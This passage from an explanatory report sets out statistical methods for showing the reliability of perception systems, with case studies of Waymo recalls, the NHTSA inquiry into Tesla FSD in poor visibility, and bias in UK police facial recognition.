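Suppose the 3,000 clean trials are 100 frames from each of 30 drives. If all the frames from a drive succeed or fail together, the team effectively has only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%. For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same drive. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%.

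A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, which measures how much failures cluster. The team has to estimate ρ from earlier failures or count each drive as one trial, as Patel and Jung did. Staged tests have the same problem, since 300 runs with one dummy in one coat at one spot on the track are closer to one trial than to 300.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model the dependence between tests by adding a second unknown quantity, the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed.

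Independence matters just as much when a developer relies on a second sensor or a second program. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a system in which three programs vote, so it fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour roughly once in several billion hours. But if some inputs are hard for all of them, joint failures might occur once in 10 million hours. A team that tested for 100 years would probably not see one, and could mistake that result for proof that the programs fail independently.

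Such shared failures are common. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, if a camera and a lidar both degrade in heavy spray, multiplying their separate miss rates would understate the risk that both miss.

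### Failures too rare to test for

Under the rule of three, a failure as rare as a traffic death takes a very large amount of testing to assess. Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

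That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence and 80% power would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same fleet. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would cover the miles sooner but would need just as many, and the software will change many times along the way.

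Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and other life-critical software, for which designers may demand a failure probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They also considered fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. At the fitted rate of improvement, the program would reach the target once its 23rd bug was removed, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years.

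Testing brings diminishing returns because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In a command and control system described in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

They also derived a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of running for a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of getting through another 50 is about 95%, but the chance of getting through another 1,000 is only 50%. A failure-free record therefore supports a limited extension of the same operation, but not a release to a fleet that will drive a thousand times as far.

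How much of this applies to a known perception defect depends on what the developer claims. Nobody can show by test driving that a defect causes no extra deaths, but missed pedestrians are much more common than pedestrian deaths, and a team can count the misses. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 1.6 million failure-free miles would be enough for a claim about reported crashes, which shows how much the choice of event matters.

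Knowing what triggers the defect can also shorten testing. Butler and Finelli are otherwise pessimistic about testing, but they allow an exception for systems that face an input rarely and can be tested quickly. If the input comes once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion target is 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight control software processes ten or more inputs a second. A triggering condition that occurs once a month and can be reproduced at will is closer to their exception, although a realistic trial on a track takes minutes rather than a tenth of a second.

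### Starting from partial knowledge

Developers reasonably object that the rule of three leaves out what they already know from design reviews, component tests and experience with earlier systems. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results. But when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and engineers often choose its shape for mathematical convenience.

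Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only the lowest failure rate that is physically possible and how confident they are that the actual rate meets an ambitious goal. Infinitely many priors fit that description, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a clean test, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the good possibilities exactly at the goal ε and the bad ones just above the claimed limit p, where they are hardest to tell from a system that meets the claim. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, then after n clean trials the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

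θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and the claim is 1 in 1,000. The formula gives these numbers of clean trials for 95% confidence in the claim:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean trials |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Good prior evidence can remove the need for most of the testing, while a sceptic needs more trials than the rule of three gives. With 80% prior confidence and a lowest possible failure rate of one in a million, a single failure raises the requirement from 1,730 trials to about 8,500, because the worst prior now includes the possibility that a good system almost never fails.

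This partly answers the pessimists, but Zhao and colleagues concede that some targets will stay out of reach. The method also depends on θ, the prior confidence. A developer and a critic who disagree about whether a defect is minor will disagree about θ, and the table shows that its value can change the required testing sevenfold. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation. They calculated that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, this justifies only an 11 in 12 expectation that it will succeed again, even assuming the new project resembles the old ones.

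Cautious analysis cannot make up for poor records either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor does not know how many were dangerous. They found that even a deliberately cautious treatment of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after braking also does not show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

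### Separate estimates for separate situations

Most of the methods so far produce one failure rate for the whole system. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and updating it as test or field data come in. They tried this with an object detector on BDD100K, a public set of driving images. These are the results for people:

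| Situation | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall figure of 65% is precise but useless to anyone who wants to know about fog. Herd and colleagues estimate 25% for fog at dawn or dusk. This is slightly above the raw share because their method adds two notional observations to keep tiny samples from producing extreme results. They take the wide uncertainty as a reason to collect more data in those conditions or to restrict deployment.

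The evidence may already be stronger than that. If the 22 people were independent trials, the 95% interval would be about 8% to 45%, entirely below the overall figure. But several of them may appear in the same image, in which case the interval should be wider.

Dividing the data by ten conditions with three values each creates 59,049 situations, and most of them will be nearly empty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. Failures may cluster inside a situation, for instance among people in dark clothes at night. Performance can drift, and the method gives no warning about situations that nobody listed. Wrong labels also distort the estimates, and performance in fog looked better when Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day detections as fog. For a known defect, the method is still clearly better than a pooled rate because engineers can make the triggering condition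 one of the situations.

### Tests chosen after the results

The calculations also assume that the team fixed the test before seeing the outcome. Suppose a detector fails in 1 of 1,000 trials and the team needs 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time. But if the team finds an excuse for every failure (the dummy was badly placed, the lens was dirty) and starts counting again, it is certain to get a clean run eventually. On average, this takes about 19,000 trials, with 19 failures explained away. A report on only the last 3,000 trials can be accurate and still mislead.

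Choosing among analyses has a similar effect. If a team tries ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing a bad system, the chance that at least one passes it is about 40%. There can be valid reasons to exclude a run, such as a test dummy falling over. The usual protection is to write down beforehand what counts as a trial, which runs the team may exclude, what limit it wants to show and when it will stop testing.

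Testing on scenes that engineers used to find or repair a defect shows only that the repair works on those scenes, as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash did. A claim about other scenes needs testing on material that the engineers have not worked on.

### Simulations without the defect

Simulation can provide far more test encounters than road driving, but it can reveal a defect only if it reproduces the conditions that trigger it. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, had simulated more than 10 billion miles, against some 20 million on the road. If a simulator does not reproduce the way low sun washes out a camera image, the detector will pass a million simulated encounters whether or not it has the defect. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 failures in a million encounters, but that bound would apply only to driving without glare.

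Before counting simulated runs as evidence, a team can check whether the simulator reproduces the defect. The team rebuilds real scenes in which the detector failed and runs the same version of the software on them in the simulator. Suppose the detector missed 20 of 100 pedestrians in the real scenes. If it misses none of the simulated copies, simulated runs without misses are no evidence about this defect. If it misses about 20, and mostly the same ones, the team has some reason to trust the simulator for this trigger and this version.

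The calculated confidence does not account for errors in the simulator. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses that put the probability of accidents as low as required are "so often wrong", and not because of human wickedness. A bound of 1 in 100,000 means little if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simulator lacks the relevant physics.

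### Retesting after a software change

A failure-free record applies only to the software version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, so even the claim that a new version is "no worse than before" needs a long failure-free run of that version. Taken strictly, this means that a developer who updates the software every month would have to start a new record every month.

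Zhao and colleagues offer a middle way, in which the assessor states what they know about how the new failure rate relates to the old one, and the method again assumes the worst about the rest. Old evidence then counts only as far as the stated relation is sound. If an assessor is 90% sure that a change did no harm, no number of old tests can reduce the remaining 10% of doubt. Salako and Muhammad also describe a staged approach by Bishop and colleagues, in which the developer releases a few vehicles first, claims safe operation only for a limited period ahead, and releases more as the clean record grows.

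How much testing a team must repeat depends on what it changed. If it only lowers the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, it can apply the new threshold to its stored scores and recount the misses and false alarms exactly. If it retrains the network, any score may change, so an update meant to improve detection in low sun could also affect scores for wheelchair users. The team can still use the old scenes for a paired comparison, but it has to run them all again. If it changes only the planner, the detection results remain valid, but the team needs new closed-loop tests to check whether the misses are still harmless.

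## Restricting operation and warning when perception degrades

Testing often reveals a defect that the developer can neither fix soon nor show to be harmless. The developer may still argue for release because the system will prevent the defect from causing harm, either by staying out of the conditions that trigger it or by detecting when its perception is degraded and then slowing down, stopping or alerting a driver.

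Both arguments depend on something recognising the triggering condition early enough and on the response itself being safe. A restriction seems the more reliable choice if it needs no perception, and whether it needs any depends on how engineers define the conditions it excludes.

### What a restriction has to recognise

A car can stay off freeways using only a map and its own position. Keeping it off flooded roads is harder, because it needs to know which roads are flooded and a weather forecast is only a rough guide. Avoiding roadworks is harder still, because crews move cones during the night and a list of planned closures may be out of date when the car arrives. If the list omits a closure, the car has to recognise the roadworks with its own sensors, and it is restricted because it does that badly.

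Suppose a car fails to recognise one road closure in ten, and its developer steers it away from every closure on a list that covers 90% of closures. If the unlisted closures are no harder to recognise than the rest, the car now fails at 1% of all closures instead of 10%. But unlisted closures are often emergency ones, which crews set up in a hurry with few cones and no advance signs. If the car fails at half of the unlisted closures, it still fails at 5% of all closures, so the restriction only halves the failure rate.

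A developer can avoid this by making the restriction broader than the condition, keeping the system off all freeways instead of only the closed lanes. That reduces service much more, since every trip that would have used a freeway becomes longer or impossible. Waymo tried both narrow and broad restrictions in 2026.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. Four days later it began recalling 3,791 vehicles. In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, of a safety defect. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update.

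Because of the defect, a car that detected standing water on a faster road might slow down but not stop. The problem therefore lay at least partly, and perhaps mainly, in how the car responded to water it had detected. A restriction works whether the fault is in detection or response, so the developer can keep cars away from floods before it understands why they drive into them.

The April restriction does not seem to have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, but the article gives no dates for the individual cases. Regulators treat the San Antonio event as the first incident, which suggests that Waymo discovered the defect in use. Nothing in the recall indicates that the company had accepted it beforehand.

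### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, told reporters at the launch that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo had therefore foreseen the triggering condition, but this is not evidence that it knew its cars would mishandle it.

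Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that from early April 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California drove past ramp-closure signs and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, after these incidents and more than a month after the first, and filed a recall in June. The filing covered 3,871 vehicles and at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

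Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the two possible causes named in the filing. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception defect, or give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning fault. A company that repairs only one of these faults will still have cars entering closed lanes.

Waymo returned to freeways in July, relying on updated software to repair the defect. It knew about the defect by then, whether or not it had known in November 2025, so the July return is the better example of a release with a known defect. By the rule of three, about 300 independent closures without a failure would have supported a claim that the new software failed at fewer than 1 in 100.

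The earlier measure did not stop eight more Waymo cars from entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating limits to keep them away from closed lanes, but three days later another three drove into a coned-off work zone, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites the filing. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

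| Incidents in 2026 | Restriction that followed | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April: car enters a flooded road | Weather controls and map changes, the same day | Waymo |
| Cars enter flooded streets | Service pause in Georgia and Texas, May | Waymo |
| April and May: 13 entries into closed freeway zones | No freeway rides, May to July | Waymo |
| 1 October to 6 November: eight entries into closed freeway lanes | Limits aimed at closed lanes, 6 November | Waymo |
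| 9 November: three more entries | Further limits, 10 and 11 November | Waymo |
| The November incidents as a whole | No driverless cars on California freeways, 11 November | California DMV |
| The same | No driverless freeway rides in other states, announced by 17 November | Waymo |

The three entries on 9 November are the most informative because they happened while a narrow restriction was in force. They show that Waymo could not yet exclude the condition by trying to exclude closed lanes alone, though they don't show how many closures the restriction kept cars away from.

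### The California ban and the November recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, imposed its ban in response to two events that happened after the June recall. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates them to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

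The earlier incidents still mattered to the decision. According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the new ones happened despite a prior restriction and after corrective action. The DMV called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and set no end date for the ban. Before the ban can end, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Until then, it can test on freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel.

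On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and is part of the same episode as the ban. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced this recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways.

The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car detected the officer's signal to stop and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, the software had not kept applying the command while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it discarded its record of a pedestrian's earlier movements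 whenever it changed her label. For a restriction or a warning to work, the system has to recognise the condition and retain that information. Waymo finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Waymo says in its defence that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that its cars crash far less than human drivers do. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

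That is a reasonable argument about the service as a whole, but it gives little assurance that a road worker behind the cones is safe. Even if the 11 entries in October and November were independent, the absence of a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of nearly one in four. The entries were probably not all independent, since three happened on the same day.

### Smoke

In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). The recall alone doesn't show whether Zoox knew of the problem before it put the cars on the road.

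Smoke is a hard case for restrictions because no map or forecast shows where something will catch fire. A developer can close a street to its cars once the fire service has reported a fire, but the first cars may arrive before the report. The restriction then depends on self-monitoring, because those cars have to recognise the smoke while it is degrading their view.

### Detecting the impairment with the impaired sense

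Some impairments are obvious in a camera image. Mud on the lens produces a patch that never changes, and direct sun produces a white patch. Thin fog or dust is harder to notice because it hides distant objects but leaves an image that otherwise looks normal. An empty road and a road with a grey lorry hidden in dust can look nearly the same, and the detector reports no objects in either case. Its confidence scores are little help because an object it has missed has no score.

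Self-monitoring is still possible. People can notice fog even though it impairs their sight, and a network can learn to recognise haze in an image even when it cannot detect what is behind it. But a developer who relies on such a monitor should test it on the scenes where the main detector failed. A monitor that flags 90% of foggy scenes will prevent few collisions if the remaining 10% include most of the scenes in which the detector fails to detect the car ahead.

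The usual solution is to compare the camera with a source that fails for different reasons. Fog affects radar only slightly. A map can also help. If it shows a large road sign 150 metres ahead and the camera can't find it, either visibility is poor or the sign is gone. Weather reports are a third source, but a coarse one. All three have errors, but a low sun does not cause them.

The monitor also has to detect degraded perception early enough for the car to slow down. Suppose a car is doing 108 km/h on a clear road towards a fog bank where its cameras can see only 40 metres. On a dry road, with the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, it can stop within 40 metres only if it is going 60 km/h or slower. Slowing from 108 to 60 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 155 metres, so the car has to detect the fog at least that far ahead.

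If the car detects the fog only on entering it and brakes gently, it spends more than six seconds driving too fast for its reduced sensor range. Braking three times as hard cuts this to about two seconds, but the driver behind is in the same fog and may not see the brake lights in time, and stopping in the lane is worse. The car can instead alert the person in the driving seat, but that person needs time to take over and may be facing the same fog or glare.

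### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision, and perceives the road with cameras alone. Tesla has advertised it as not limited to specific conditions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla to comment on a list of statements that includes both. The case for using FSD in poor visibility therefore depends more on the system's self-monitoring and the driver than on keeping it out of bad conditions.

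NHTSA opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of that self-monitoring on 18 March 2026. The alleged defect is that FSD's "degradation detection system" fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. A preliminary evaluation had begun in October 2024 with four crashes.

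In the crashes NHTSA examined, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has said that the data "raise concerns" about the system, but it has not determined that FSD has a safety defect. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

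The figure of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles does not give a useful crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in glare, fog or dust with FSD switched on. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla has since developed an update to the monitor. By the company's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Journalists sometimes report this as "would have affected", and the effect could have been anything from preventing a crash to giving a slightly earlier alert. The update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes. When NHTSA opened its analysis, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

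In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the missing measurements. For each condition in which the system hands control back, NHTSA demands the time from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until the driver gets an alert. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and for a description of the conditions that the system cannot recognise. It is reasonable to ask any developer that relies on self-monitoring for such a description, but the developer can list only the conditions it has discovered by other means.

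### The cost of false alarms

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it did this and whether it studied the effect on drivers. The change appears to make the warning easier to miss, though there can be a legitimate reason for quieter alerts.

Suppose visibility is poor in 1 of every 200 minutes of driving. A monitor catches 90% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 20,000 minutes, it gives 90 correct alerts and 199 false ones. More than two-thirds of the alerts are false, so drivers may learn to ignore them all. The developer can raise the alert threshold, which would miss more real cases, or make the alert less intrusive. NHTSA is trying to find out, among other things, why Tesla made the 2024 change.

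Tesla had already had trouble with a different kind of false alarm. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into "phantom braking", in which cars lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing in front of them. Complaints increased after Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but they also increased after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking, so publicity may account for part of the rise. NHTSA has since closed the case, citing Tesla's software changes, a fall in complaints and the low hazard (*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, 2026).

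Fewer false alarms are an improvement only if the system doesn't miss more hazards as a result. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks for every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with its effect on false negatives.

### What Tesla knew about radar

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation monitor as part of that change. The company evidently expected that cameras alone would sometimes have poor visibility. NHTSA alleges that the monitor fails to detect common cases of glare and dust, but Tesla's decision to add the monitor doesn't show that it knew about this defect.

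Musk said at the time that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. A car may indeed drive better on most days without a radar that often detects obstacles that do not exist. But average performance over all driving is weak evidence of how the car performs in fog, where the camera is at its worst and a second sensor is most valuable.

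The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing the update to the monitor the next day. Tesla thought the monitor needed work by then at the latest, but the dates don't show how much it knew earlier.

An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" may help to answer that. Tesla had submitted it earlier in the investigation, and on 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked for everything connected with it, including emails, test records and an explanation of how it relates to design changes. The agency said the document "appears particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. If engineers wrote it before Tesla switched to cameras alone and described crashes that radar had prevented, it would be strong evidence that Tesla knew what it was giving up. If it was a later proposal, or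 an account of one test, it would be much weaker evidence.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension, giving the company until 23 September to answer the question about false alarms. Tesla's reply about the radar document does not appear to be public, and much of the file is withheld. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns a reply that Tesla claimed was entirely confidential, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page and found that nearly all were either completely redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. As of November 2026, the investigation still appears to be open.

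## Relying on a person to catch the error

Tesla's visibility alert helps only if the driver notices it and takes over in time. Developers of many other systems also rely on a person, arguing that a perception defect is acceptable because a trained reviewer checks the output before anything happens.

The argument that a person will catch the error holds only if that person can see the error, has time to look for it, judges it without being swayed by the machine, and does the check every time. Uber's safeguard in Tempe failed the last condition because the operator had been looking towards her phone. She would also have had only seconds to react. A police officer reviewing a face match can take hours, so the argument is more likely to hold for police facial recognition than for driving.

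### Searching 19 million custody photographs

The Police National Database (PND) pools records from police forces across the UK, including about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. An officer can submit a "probe" image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's CCTV. Software from Cognitec scores each custody photograph for similarity to the probe and returns a list of the best candidates. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, as opposed to live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera. They run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published with the results of an independent test.

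Two people are supposed to review each match. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who looks again and considers the other evidence. Police treat a match as "intelligence", a lead to follow and not evidence of identity, so officers must corroborate it before they act, for example by finding out where the person was at the time.

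### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office and described it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 reference images. The reference images were nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

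In 3,513 searches, the reference images included another photograph of the person in the probe. With no threshold, the software ranked the correct face first in 3,510 of those searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the correct face second in two more and could not process the image in the remaining search.

The other 3,914 searches had no true match, so every face the software returned was wrong. Without a threshold, the software always returns at least one face. In this table, a false positive is a search that returned at least one candidate when there was no true match, and the groups refer to the person in the probe image.

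| Threshold | Correct face found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A false positive harms the innocent person whose custody photograph the system returns, not the unknown person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group.

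At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for white women was 0.1%, which led newspapers to report that the software misidentifies Black women almost 100 times as often. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself. But the rate for Black women is clearly higher, since even the lower end of its 95% interval is about 5%. At 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, though a test with more volunteers might have detected them.

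Police get different rates from these in practice. The volunteers' faces were in focus and large in the frame, but a CCTV still may be dark or blurred, which can lower the score of a true match. The PND also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so it includes more people who happen to resemble a suspect. The laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality.

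The mix of people the police search for also matters. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. On that basis, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong faces ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. For Asian men the figures are 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%.

The laboratory evaluated only what the software returned, and it describes any correction of bias by operators as "beyond the scope of this evaluation". The results therefore establish the defect but do not show whether officers correct for it, which was the safeguard that was supposed to make the defect acceptable.

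### Raising and lowering the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey describe both decisions in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using NPCC documents.

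The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later reviewed the episode. According to its account, reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the NPCC told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. The two accounts may date the start of the change differently, but both suggest that the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

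The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The NPCC acknowledged in its documents that the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many of those lost matches were correct. If one in ten was, police lost 1,050 good leads a month and avoided 9,450 bad ones, and if nine in ten were, those numbers are reversed. The inspectorate says that both false positives and successful matches fell, but neither account reports how much each fell. Police could have estimated this by checking how the investigations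 ended for a few hundred of the lost matches.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary puts the chance of returning a true match at the police's operational threshold at "over 99%". In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that figure. If the Home Office took its figure from the same test, police are probably using a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of the laboratory's searches without a true match returned a wrong face, as did around 10% or more of those for Black women.

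The Home Office describes the problem more mildly, saying the system is more likely to include some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which Black women had the highest false positive rate at every threshold that produced any.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, did not hear about the bias until late November 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

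### The case for relying on officers

The Home Office and the police do not deny the bias but say that "manual safeguards" deal with it. Every potential match goes to a trained user and an investigating officer, and the software makes no decisions. These safeguards were in place before the test, and the Home Office says they reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office reports that the police are confident that their training and practices "protect the public from the identified bias".

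There is a good argument for this. If the software misses a true match, police may fail to identify a rapist or find a missing person. If it returns a wrong face and an officer rejects it, the officer loses a few minutes. A low threshold is then the right choice, and a developer who insisted on fewer false positives would be protecting people from a harm that officers already prevent. Police also had other options, such as pausing their use of the software. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition over possible bias. But during a pause, police would have lost the correct leads too.

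The argument depends on how many wrong candidates the officers reject, and the Home Office's summary gives no figure for this.

Suppose officers reject 80% of wrong candidates, whatever the person's ethnicity or sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate falls from 9.9% to about 2% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.02% for white women. Black women are still about 100 times as likely as white women to be falsely matched. Officers would have to reject 99 of every 100 wrong candidates to bring the rate for Black women down to the rate for white women before review.

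Review can therefore make a biased system much safer without making it any fairer. It narrows the relative gap between groups only if officers catch a larger share of the software's errors in the groups where it makes the most. That is possible but unlikely unless someone has trained or tested them for it.

### Telling lookalikes apart

The wrong faces that reach an officer are the ones the software found most like the probe among millions of photographs. An officer who can easily tell two random people apart may still mistake one of these faces for the person in the probe. A test of the officer's skill should therefore use the software's false positives, just as a test of a visibility monitor should use the scenes in which the main detector failed.

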